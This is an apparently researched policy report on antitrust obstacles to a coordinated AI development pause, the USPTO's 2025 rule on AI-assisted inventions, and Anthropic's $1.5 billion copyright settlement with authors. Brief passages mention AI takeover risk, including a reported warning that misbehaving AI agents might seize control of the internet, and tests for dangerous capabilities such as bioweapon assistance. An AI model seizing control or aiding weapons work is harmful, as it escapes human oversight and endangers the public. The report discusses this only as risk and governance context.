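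Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Two drug makers that share a laboratory might reduce competition in research but bring a medicine to market that neither could have developed alone, and a court would consider both effects. Other agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples. If three bakeries agreed that each would bake a thousand fewer loaves, the price of bread would rise, and a court would not consider their reasons.

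Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court ruled against the NCAA's limits on televised college football in that case, but it applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist unless the competing teams agree on something.

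AI companies could also point out that a pause would leave existing models on sale and affect only how fast new ones improve. The Supreme Court has said that courts should apply the per se rule only to kinds of restraint they know well, and courts have seen few agreements to delay a dangerous technology. This gives the companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason, but their lawyers would be unwise to count on it, because delaying a better product harms customers in much the same way as withholding an existing one.

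Even if the companies won that argument, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would remain a major obstacle. The engineers' association had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, so members would not discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and judges could not make an exception because competition seemed harmful in one industry. The Court noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if badly made.

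The AI companies' argument closely resembles the engineers'. The July signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down, and Amodei warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Both blame the danger on competition, which is the defence the Court rejected. Safety can still count when it improves what customers buy. If several developers share a test for dangerous behaviour and each then sells a more reliable product, they can present the test as a benefit to competition. That argument would be much harder to make for an agreement to sell nothing new for a year.

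The penalties are severe enough to discourage even companies with a fairly good legal case. The Justice Department can prosecute the plainest violations as crimes. Customers can sue for three times their loss, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $2 of value each per month for a year, they would lose $480 million and the companies would owe $1.44 billion. Because courts can hold each participant liable for the whole sum, joining such an agreement is risky even for a minor party.

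### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. According to Huamani, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

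Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the claim, and the Supreme Court made such dismissals easier to obtain in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, since competitors may lawfully watch each other and reach the same decision.

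The plaintiffs' best evidence is the sequence of events. In July, staff at the companies said that no one could slow down alone, and on a single day in September the companies endorsed a joint plan. An agreement need not be written or secret, and a public invitation followed by public acceptances can be one. But the acceptances contained no terms, and "I agree" may only express an opinion. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought the real coordination was still to come. The July statement is also weak evidence, since its signatories were petitioning the government, and US courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims even when the lobbyists want less competition.

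An agreement can break the law before anyone acts on it, but to win damages the subscribers would also have to prove that it injured them. That would be difficult, because it is hard to say how good a chatbot would have been if its maker had moved faster. The suit looks weak on the public statements alone. Private messages between the companies could strengthen it, but the plaintiffs can normally demand those only if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

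### Designs for a joint pause

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by two governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which ties a pause to the results of safety tests:

1. Evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models.
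4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme defined beforehand.

This is much narrower than a general halt, because a developer can carry on if its models pass the tests and do not resemble any that failed. Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to make companies comply, and stronger commitments carry more antitrust risk.

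| Version | What holds a developer to it | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, since each developer decides alone | Any developer can ignore it |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract between each developer and the same auditor | Uncertain | One firm's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Formal agreement | A contract among the developers | High, possibly illegal per se | It openly limits output |

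Using a mutual auditor might not protect the developers from a claim that they colluded, even though they sign nothing with each other. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a large toy retailer made separate deals with manufacturers, who promised not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each manufacturer was willing only if its competitors did the same. The court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another through the retailer. Anthropic has said publicly that it would pause if others verifiably did so too. If every developer signed with an auditor on that understanding, a plaintiff would cite *Toys "R" Us* to argue that the developers had also agreed with one another.

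An auditor has a better reason for its rules than a retailer protecting its sales, and a court might weigh that under the rule of reason. The contracts could be easier to defend if they stopped only the dangerous work, left prices and unrelated products alone, and kept each company's plans secret from the others. Amodei's embedded evaluators are legally safer still, as long as each company decides on its own whether to admit them and how to respond to their findings. The legal risk rises if the same evaluators pass release dates between companies or gain the power to stop every company at once.

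These precautions also weaken the pause. A rival will trust a pause only if it can see a clear promise, learn when another company has stopped, check that the work has ended, and punish cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff in court. The promise is evidence that the companies agreed, the notices that they communicated about output, the inspections that they policed the deal, and the punishment that they meant it to bind. Cartels need the same four things, for the reason shown in the payoff table. A vague promise is easier to defend in court, but competitors have little reason to believe it.

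### Keeping the law as it is

Opponents of any change can argue that the law already allows companies to slow down individually, let in evaluators, publish safety research and lobby for regulation. Companies can also set technical standards through an open organisation, and courts judge this under the rule of reason if the process is fair. The subscribers argue that a competitive market rewards responsible developers, which has some merit. A business that worries about an AI agent damaging its systems can move to a safer supplier, and rivals have good reason to expose each other's failures.

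This side's best evidence is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay the devices it was supposed to develop. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Companies that cooperate for the public good can end up protecting themselves from having to do better, and outsiders may not notice for years.

Critics of the AI companies see a similar danger. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Even if Amodei is sincere, an agreed speed limit could keep the leading companies ahead by preventing a smaller company that had found a faster way to improve its models from catching up. A pause therefore raises the same worry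 about control by a few firms that motivates the review of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

The argument from competition works best for harms that customers notice, and badly for a catastrophe that mostly hurts outsiders, because customers don't pay extra to protect strangers in other countries. If Amodei's account of the risk is roughly right, competition will produce too little safety of this kind, and restraint by individual companies will not make up the shortfall.

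### Guidance and business review letters

Antitrust agencies could explain which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry on such collaboration, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI labs. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could state when a pause would fall under the rule of reason.

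A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The review process can be quick when officials want it to be. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies aimed to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days. The process would suit a scheme like the mutual auditor, because officials could read the contracts and demand changes before anyone signed.

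The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, collected antitrust experts' views on cooperation over safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that officials should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it. At least one respondent wanted "an exemption or guidance" for any explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope without it. Because the respondents specialize in competition, their answers are better evidence about what the law can handle than about how dangerous AI is.

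A letter does not bind courts, customers or the states. The September plaintiffs could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved all of Amodei's plan. Guidance is probably enough for sharing test results and incident reports, where the legal risk is modest and lawyers mainly need reassurance, but it would not make a binding pause safe to sign.

### An exemption

The strongest reason for an exemption is that only Congress can protect the companies from everyone who might sue. Supporters can also cite precedents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about computer threats without antitrust liability, but does not excuse price-fixing. The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. The government used that power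 for medical supplies in 2020. No one has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI, and an administration that talks of AI companies shutting out competitors is unlikely to try.

An exemption could be equally limited. It might cover only pauses that follow a failed test, require a government observer at every meeting, exclude discussion of prices and customers, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would address much of the fear of collusion, but a developer could still decline to pause and benefit from the others' restraint. A respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also feared that a law written for today's technology would soon be outdated.

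American permission would not protect the companies in Europe either. EU competition law expressly lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. EU law allows restrictive agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, but the companies would have to prove that theirs met this test.

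### A law that orders the pause

Congress could instead require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary scheme, and fines would change the payoffs in the way the table shows is necessary. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

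It also answers Karpf's question about who should set the pace, because elected politicians, whom voters could remove, would choose the thresholds. The government has already slowed individual companies without asking them to agree on anything. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those decisions followed few published rules, which is a good reason to write proper ones.

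A statute needs a test that measures danger well enough to justify stopping a valuable product, and an agency able to run it. The threshold has to be low enough to apply before a dangerous model exists, but not so low that it holds back harmless research. Setting this up would also take time, and Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. If he is right, Congress would have to agree on thresholds and fund the agency, and the agency would have to hire its testers, by the middle of 2027.

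## The US patent office's 2025 rule on AI-assisted inventions

Patent law deliberately lets an inventor keep competitors out of a market for about twenty years, although antitrust law tries to keep markets open. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and to ask only whether a human conceived the invention. The rule makes patents on AI-assisted inventions fairly easy to obtain, but it is much less certain that those patents will survive in court.

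### The bargain behind patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to exclude others from using an invention, in return for publishing a description that lets other specialists make it. Suppose an enzyme would cost a company $50 million to develop and a competitor $1 million to copy. Without a patent, the competitor could undercut the company, so the company might never develop the enzyme. With a patent, customers pay more for some years, but they get the enzyme, and anyone can produce it from the published description once the patent expires.

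If an AI model can design an equally good enzyme for $10,000, somebody would probably have produced it even without a patent, so customers pay high prices for years and get little in return. Low costs also make it practical to patent thousands of variants, which is the danger Forethought's paper describes. But design is often a small part of the cost. A new drug still needs clinical trials that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would pay for them if a rival could sell the same drug straight after approval.

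The 2025 rule concerns inventions that people make with AI, such as a drug that a model helped to design. A new method of training models is an invention in AI technology, even if an engineer thought of it without AI, and the main obstacle to patenting it is that courts refuse patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, rejected patents on applying ordinary machine learning to television schedules. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* covers the two subjects separately. Copyright law, under which Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, covers the books that developers train models on.

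### From *Thaler v. Vidal* to the 2025 guidance

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions*. The court expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

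The USPTO gave its first answer to the open question in February 2024. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute over an artificial eye lens, which courts use to decide who counts as an inventor when several people have worked together. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets it out, each person must:

1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or to making it work;
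2. contribute something that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas.

The office applied these conditions even to one person working alone with an AI system. In effect, examiners had to treat the AI as a colleague and judge whether the person had contributed enough alongside it. In *The Human Element*, Masanka (2026) calls this misplaced because the court wrote the test to compare people with each other.

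The office withdrew the whole approach in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) reasons that a person who invents alone with AI has no joint inventor to be compared with, because an AI system cannot legally be one. The *Pannu* conditions still apply when several people work together, but a lone inventor faces only the old test of conception, which requires "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. The inventor must know every feature of the claimed invention so clearly that a person of ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The USPTO said in its announcement that the change carried out an order by President Trump to revise the previous administration's AI policies.

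Read literally, the new test is harder to pass because it requires the complete idea, whereas in 2024 someone who had supplied half of an idea could qualify. Lawyers disagree about whether the test is really that strict. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, write that a human must form the idea of each claimed feature. Masanka still describes the question as whether a person made a significant contribution to the conception.

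In practice the new rule is easier on applicants. Under the guidance, examiners presume that the people named on the form are the true inventors, and reject claims when the form lists an AI system as an inventor. An applicant who names only people will therefore rarely have to explain what the AI did.

### Europe, the UK, Japan and China

Thaler filed similar applications around the world. Between 2021 and 2025, the European Patent Office's board of appeal, the UK Supreme Court and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court all decided that an inventor must be human. China's patent office forbids applicants to name an AI as an inventor. Under its guidance on AI, a person must have made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features. This standard resembles the American rule of 2024 more than the current one. South Africa registered a DABUS patent in 2021, but its patent office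 does not examine whether applications deserve a patent.

The larger difference is in the consequences of naming the wrong inventor. The European Patent Office does not check whether the named inventor made the invention. In Britain, only someone with a better right to the patent can have it revoked on this ground, and an AI system has no such right. A competitor accused of infringement there therefore cannot normally defend itself by showing that an AI system had the idea, although it can try this defence in the United States.

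### Three people and a protein

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the designs bound to five different targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* article. A protein that attaches firmly to a chosen target can block a virus or mark a cancer cell, so a company would want to patent it.

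Suppose a laboratory uses such a model to find a protein that binds to a receptor on cancer cells. Its patent covers one exact sequence of amino acids in a claim, the numbered sentence that defines what the owner controls. Three people in the laboratory each think they are the inventor.

The first is a biologist who chose the receptor and asked the model for something that would bind to it. This is the easiest case, because the biologist had a goal but no protein in mind, and so did not conceive the protein. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, a law firm's summary of its own 2026 law review article, cites several older decisions in which merely identifying a problem did not count as conception. It also describes a similar real project, in which researchers asked an AI system to search roughly 24,000 approved drug products for the best treatment for a form of Castleman disease, a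 rare disorder of the lymph nodes. The system picked adalimumab, and a patient whom other treatments had failed went into long-term remission.

The second person wrote a detailed prompt specifying a bundle of three helices, the part of the receptor the protein should touch, and a few amino acids at the point of contact. That person has a good argument for having conceived those features, but the model generated the rest of the sequence. Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* considers a similar case, a claimed mutation that no human conceived, and concludes that it has no lawful inventor.

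The laboratory could claim only what the prompt specified, which was any three-helix protein that touches the receptor in that way. But this claim might cover millions of proteins, most of which nobody has made. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had not taught others how to make the full range. The prompt writer may therefore have conceived a claim that is too broad to be valid, since the model supplied the details needed for the narrow one.

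The third person received a hundred sequences, chose twenty, made them in the laboratory and found two that bound. Testing alone does not usually make someone an inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), government scientists had shown that AZT acted against HIV in human cells, but the court held that, for most of the disputed patents, company researchers had already conceived that use. However, the court's reasoning depends on a human having had the idea first.

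If only a model had the idea, the tester can point out that US law gives patents to anyone who "invents or discovers" something useful, and that no other person knew this protein would bind. In unpredictable fields, courts have sometimes accepted that conception is complete only when an experiment succeeds. But a human colleague who had supplied the same hundred sequences would probably be their inventor, and the tester learned the winning sequence by reading it off a list. The USPTO wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas" and remain tools, but did not explain whether a person who reads and understands such an idea has conceived it. The withdrawn 2024 guidance was more helpful on this point. Under it, recognising the value of an AI's output would not necessarily make someone an inventor, but a successful experiment with that output might.

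The tester has a much stronger case for being named an inventor if they change the protein. If they replace two amino acids so that it no longer clumps, and the patent claims the altered version, a human clearly conceived the change, although the model still designed most of the molecule.

Other projects have already done without one or more of these people. AI identified both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, according to Sterne Kessler's summary. In another project, AI generated, made and tested variants of the enzyme chitinase. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* gives no opinion on who invented these molecules, because it was written without the full facts or the researchers' testimony.

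### How a court might void the patent

The guidance instructs the office's examiners but does not bind judges, who interpret the Patent Act for themselves. Courts have not yet ruled on the tool approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which cites an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. A competitor sued for infringement therefore has good reason to challenge that approach. The competitor can demand the laboratory's prompts and the model's answers as evidence, but must prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* predicts such challenges as AI agents begin to work with less human involvement.

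In April 2026, a Federal Circuit decision in a dispute about deck railings increased the risk of leaving an inventor off a patent. Fortress Iron had left two co-inventors, Lin and Huang, off its patents. It found Lin and added him, but nobody could locate Huang, according to Saul Ewing's *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties Underscores Limits of Section 256 Relief*. Section 256 of the Patent Act lets a court correct such mistakes after giving everyone concerned notice and a hearing. Huang could not be given either, so the Federal Circuit held the patents invalid. It also rejected the argument that naming at least one true inventor was enough, as Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) explains. In May, Fortress Iron asked for a rehearing.

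Huang could have come forward, but if a model conceived the invention, Crowell & Moring points out, the law allows nobody to replace the wrongly named human, so the owner could never correct the patent. Nixon Peabody also warns of a "poison pill", in which a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate every claim in the patent, including those that people conceived. On this view, the laboratory could lose its claim to the altered protein because it had also claimed the model's original.

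That outcome is possible but far from certain. *Fortress Iron* concerned an omitted human inventor, and a court could reason that a patent omits no inventor when the only other contributor was a machine. The Patent Act also provides that one invalid claim does not invalidate the others, and it lets owners give up a bad claim. A judge could cancel only the claim to the original sequence. Until a court decides, companies have good reason to put doubtful claims in a separate patent.

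Applicants also have reason to keep records. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes development files that show plenty of human activity but not who conceived the invention. Exaggerating a person's role is risky. IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) warns that deliberately misnaming an inventor can make the patent unenforceable, even if the applicant later corrects the name.

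### Should ordinary skill include AI?

Besides having a human inventor, a patentable invention must not have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill" in the field, an imaginary specialist who knows all the published work but has no special creativity. The USPTO's guidance covers only inventorship, so it does not settle whether this specialist is assumed to use AI.

Suppose each protein design has an 11% chance of binding, independently of the others. The chance that twenty designs all fail is 0.89^20, or about 10%, so a laboratory that tests twenty has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Courts ask, among other things, whether a specialist would have had a reasonable expectation of success. For a protein of this kind, the answer would often be yes if the specialist had an AI model, whereas the same protein might look like a remarkable achievement if the specialist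 had none.

The patent owner can reply that this particular sequence was not predictable, even if finding some binding protein was. In *In re Deuel* (1995), the Federal Circuit accepted a similar argument about a gene and held that a known search method did not make the result obvious. It retreated from that position in *In re Kubin* (2009), after the Supreme Court told lower courts to treat obviousness less rigidly. *Kubin* makes it easier to reject inventions found through routine searches, a category that AI greatly expands.

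AIPPI, an international association of patent lawyers, has proposed a moderate rule. Garg and Chagoya Cortés report that it would assume the specialist uses AI only if people in the field would expect the average practitioner to do so. This is sensible, because the law already assumes that the imaginary specialist has the normal equipment of the trade. But the rule would be awkward to apply, because courts judge obviousness as of the filing date. In a 2032 trial, experts might have to show what an ordinary chemist could have obtained from GPT-6 in November 2026, even if OpenAI had since withdrawn the model.

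The same assumption would also affect inventorship. Conception is complete when only ordinary skill is needed to build the invention. If ordinary skill includes using a good model, the prompt writer's rough idea may count as conception, since any specialist could have a model fill in the rest. Assuming that specialists use AI would therefore make it easier to qualify as an inventor but harder to show that the invention deserves a patent. That seems better than the present result, because disputes would be about how much the invention adds to what others could already do rather than what went on in somebody's mind.

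### Publications that block later patents

An invention must also be new, and an earlier publication anywhere in the world can defeat a patent. Companies have long published ideas they do not want to patent so that competitors cannot patent them. AI makes this possible on a vast scale. Sterne Kessler's summary describes another project, in which researchers looking for an antibiotic had an AI system generate 30 million candidate compounds. They selected 22, made and tested them, and found that one, DN1, was highly active against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. If someone had already posted all 30 million structures online, the researchers might have been unable to patent DN1 itself.

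Posting a list of compounds could be a cheap defence against a company that tries to patent a whole field, but it could also discourage useful work. Someone can post a list without knowing which compound cures an infection, but the company that finds out has to pay for the trials. That company could still seek a patent on using the compound as a treatment, which usually gives weaker protection than a patent on the compound.

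A publication blocks a patent claim to a compound only if it lets a specialist make that compound, so merely listing compounds has limited effect. In 2024 the USPTO asked the public about machine-generated publications and about which tools a specialist should be assumed to have, but its 2025 guidance covered neither.

### The workload of patent examiners

PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) argues that AI agents produce patentable work faster than examiners can handle it. It cites figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, showing that applicants filed 3.7 million patent applications worldwide in 2024, up 4.9% from 2023 and the fastest growth since 2018. The increase of about 170,000 applications is a real burden but not an overwhelming one, and it covers all inventions, not only those made with AI.

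Patents on AI technology are growing much faster. Global AI patent grants passed 100,000 for the first time, according to data from the company IFI CLAIMS cited in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026). WIPO found that newly published patent families in generative AI, each a group of applications for the same invention, increased more in 2024 and 2025 together than in the preceding decade, as reported in *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026). These counts do not measure how often people invent with AI, since they would include a chatbot designed without AI's help and omit a drug designed by AI. No reliable count of AI-assisted inventions exists, partly because applicants do not normally have to report using AI.

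Scientific publishing may offer a better preview. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October the site limited each submitter to two papers a month, a cap its staff called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

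Posting a paper on arXiv is free, while a large company pays the USPTO about $2,000 to file an ordinary application and usually far more to a lawyer. These costs have probably limited the number of applications so far, but AI is making the lawyer's drafting cheaper too. The USPTO is also less free than a website to cap submissions, because the Patent Act entitles everyone who meets its conditions to a patent. It could charge more, though higher fees hurt individual inventors more than the firms with the most computing power. The five largest patent offices, which receive around 85% of the world's applications, have agreed to review their joint plan on AI, partly to make examination more efficient. AI could help examiners search earlier publications quickly, but it cannot identify who conceived an invention if the applicant does not disclose how the work was done.

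### Proposals for reform

Thaler proposed naming an AI system as the inventor and giving the patent to its owner. Applicants could then say accurately what did the work, without making up a human contribution. The main objection is that patents exist to encourage people to invent, and a machine doesn't need encouragement. The rights would go to whoever owned the system, or perhaps to the company that rented it out, which could increase the leading developers' control over other industries.

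*AI Is Inventing Molecules* proposes letting the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the relevant definitions, abolish the inventor's oath, and let any legal or equitable owner file. A patent's validity would no longer depend on who had the idea, and companies would keep publishing their inventions instead of hiding them. The article rejects a simpler law that would excuse mistakes about AI's role, because such a law would tempt people to exaggerate their own. The proposal deals well with the problem *Fortress Iron* exposed, but it would also remove the only rule that requires a human behind each patent, which would make mass patenting easier. Human researchers might also lose credit.

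A shorter patent term for AI-made inventions, perhaps five years, would fit the lower cost of making them. Applicants could avoid it by concealing what the AI did. Members of the World Trade Organization have also promised at least twenty years of protection from the filing date, so governments would have to renegotiate a treaty or create a separate kind of right.

Patent examiners could apply a higher bar for obviousness without knowing who had the idea. A higher bar would also do more than the other proposals to stop one firm from patenting everything its models can easily produce, since competitors' models could usually produce the same things. The main objection concerns medicines, which may be cheap to design but very expensive to test. But patents are not the only way to pay for trials. US law already bars regulators from approving a close copy of a new biological drug for twelve years,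 whether or not a patent covers it, and Congress could extend similar protection to other products that need costly testing.

Governments could also offer prizes and let everyone use the winning invention immediately. But officials must decide in advance what to reward, and then keep their promise to pay. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem, but argued with the prize board for years and received his last large payment only in 1773, when he was 80.

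If none of this happens, companies can keep AI-made inventions secret, as Nixon Peabody advises them to consider when there is no clear human inventor. The public then doesn't get the description that a patent would have provided. Secrecy works much better for a factory process than for a protein, whose sequence a competitor can work out from a sample. A trade secret also gives no protection against someone who reaches the same result independently, so it loses value as AI makes independent invention cheaper.

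## Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors

In the last week of November 2026, authors began to receive money from Anthropic for books it had downloaded from pirate websites more than four years earlier. The $1.5 billion settlement is the largest copyright recovery in US history and comes to about $3,000 a book. The judge had already ruled that the AI training was lawful, though many people describe the settlement as payment for it.

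### How Anthropic built its library

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021, and at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

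By 2024 Anthropic had grown uneasy about training on pirated books, but it kept them. It hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

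### Alsup's split ruling

Fair use is a US legal defence that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. A "transformative" use, which does something new with the material, is more likely to be fair.

On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on three things Anthropic had done. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use. The authors had argued that training a model resembles teaching a person to write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but concluded that they could not forbid it, because nobody pays an author again each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He also found that scanning print books was fair use, since each digital file replaced a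 paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

Alsup rejected the third use, keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic argued it needed the copies for training. But it had kept books it had decided never to train on, and Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act contains no exception for AI companies. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

The authors did not claim that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had ever shown users text copied from their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if it had. He assumed that the underlying models had memorised the books almost word for word, but this did not matter to him because filters screened what the models showed the public.

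Under this ruling, a developer's liability depends on how it got the book. If it buys a used copy for $5, scans it and trains on it, it owes the author nothing, and the author earns no royalty on the second-hand sale.

### The damages arithmetic

The pirated copies included six books by the three authors. US law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim statutory damages, a sum for each work that a jury can award without proof of loss. The sum is usually between $750 and $30,000, but it can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. On their own, the three authors could therefore have won at most $900,000 (6 × $150,000).

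In July 2025 Alsup certified a class action, which let the authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position and so increased the possible damages. The class covered only books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror that had a standard book number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to 482,460 works.

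| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

With the round figure of 500,000 works that many reports used, the range runs from $375 million to $75 billion.

Anthropic had good reason to fear the damages in the lower half of the table. Alsup had found that the co-founder who downloaded the LibGen files knew they were pirated, which is strong evidence of wilfulness. His order put Claude's annual revenue at more than $1 billion, and Fortune (2025) described the possible damages as "business-ending". Even a 5% chance of the maximum award had an expected cost of $3.6 billion, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay.

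The authors also had reasons to settle, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class certification, and a loss at trial would have left the authors with nothing. A multi-billion-dollar verdict might also have been overturned on appeal, because some judges think huge statutory awards to a large class violate the constitutional right to due process.

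The settlement's $3,000 a book is a compromise over the penalty for piracy. Anthropic had won the ruling on training, and it told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files. A developer that had bought the same books could have trained on them for the price of the paper copies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, therefore reads too much into the figure by calling it the first "court-recognised" value for AI training data.

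### Approval and payment

The two sides reached a deal in late August 2025. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that Alsup withheld approval on 8 September because he wanted to know how the lawyers would notify class members and how authors and publishers would split the money. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who later took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, a high rate for a class action.

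She awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. That left roughly $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). In August, law firms outside the lead team filed two appeals over fees, and a class member filed a third over matters including the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

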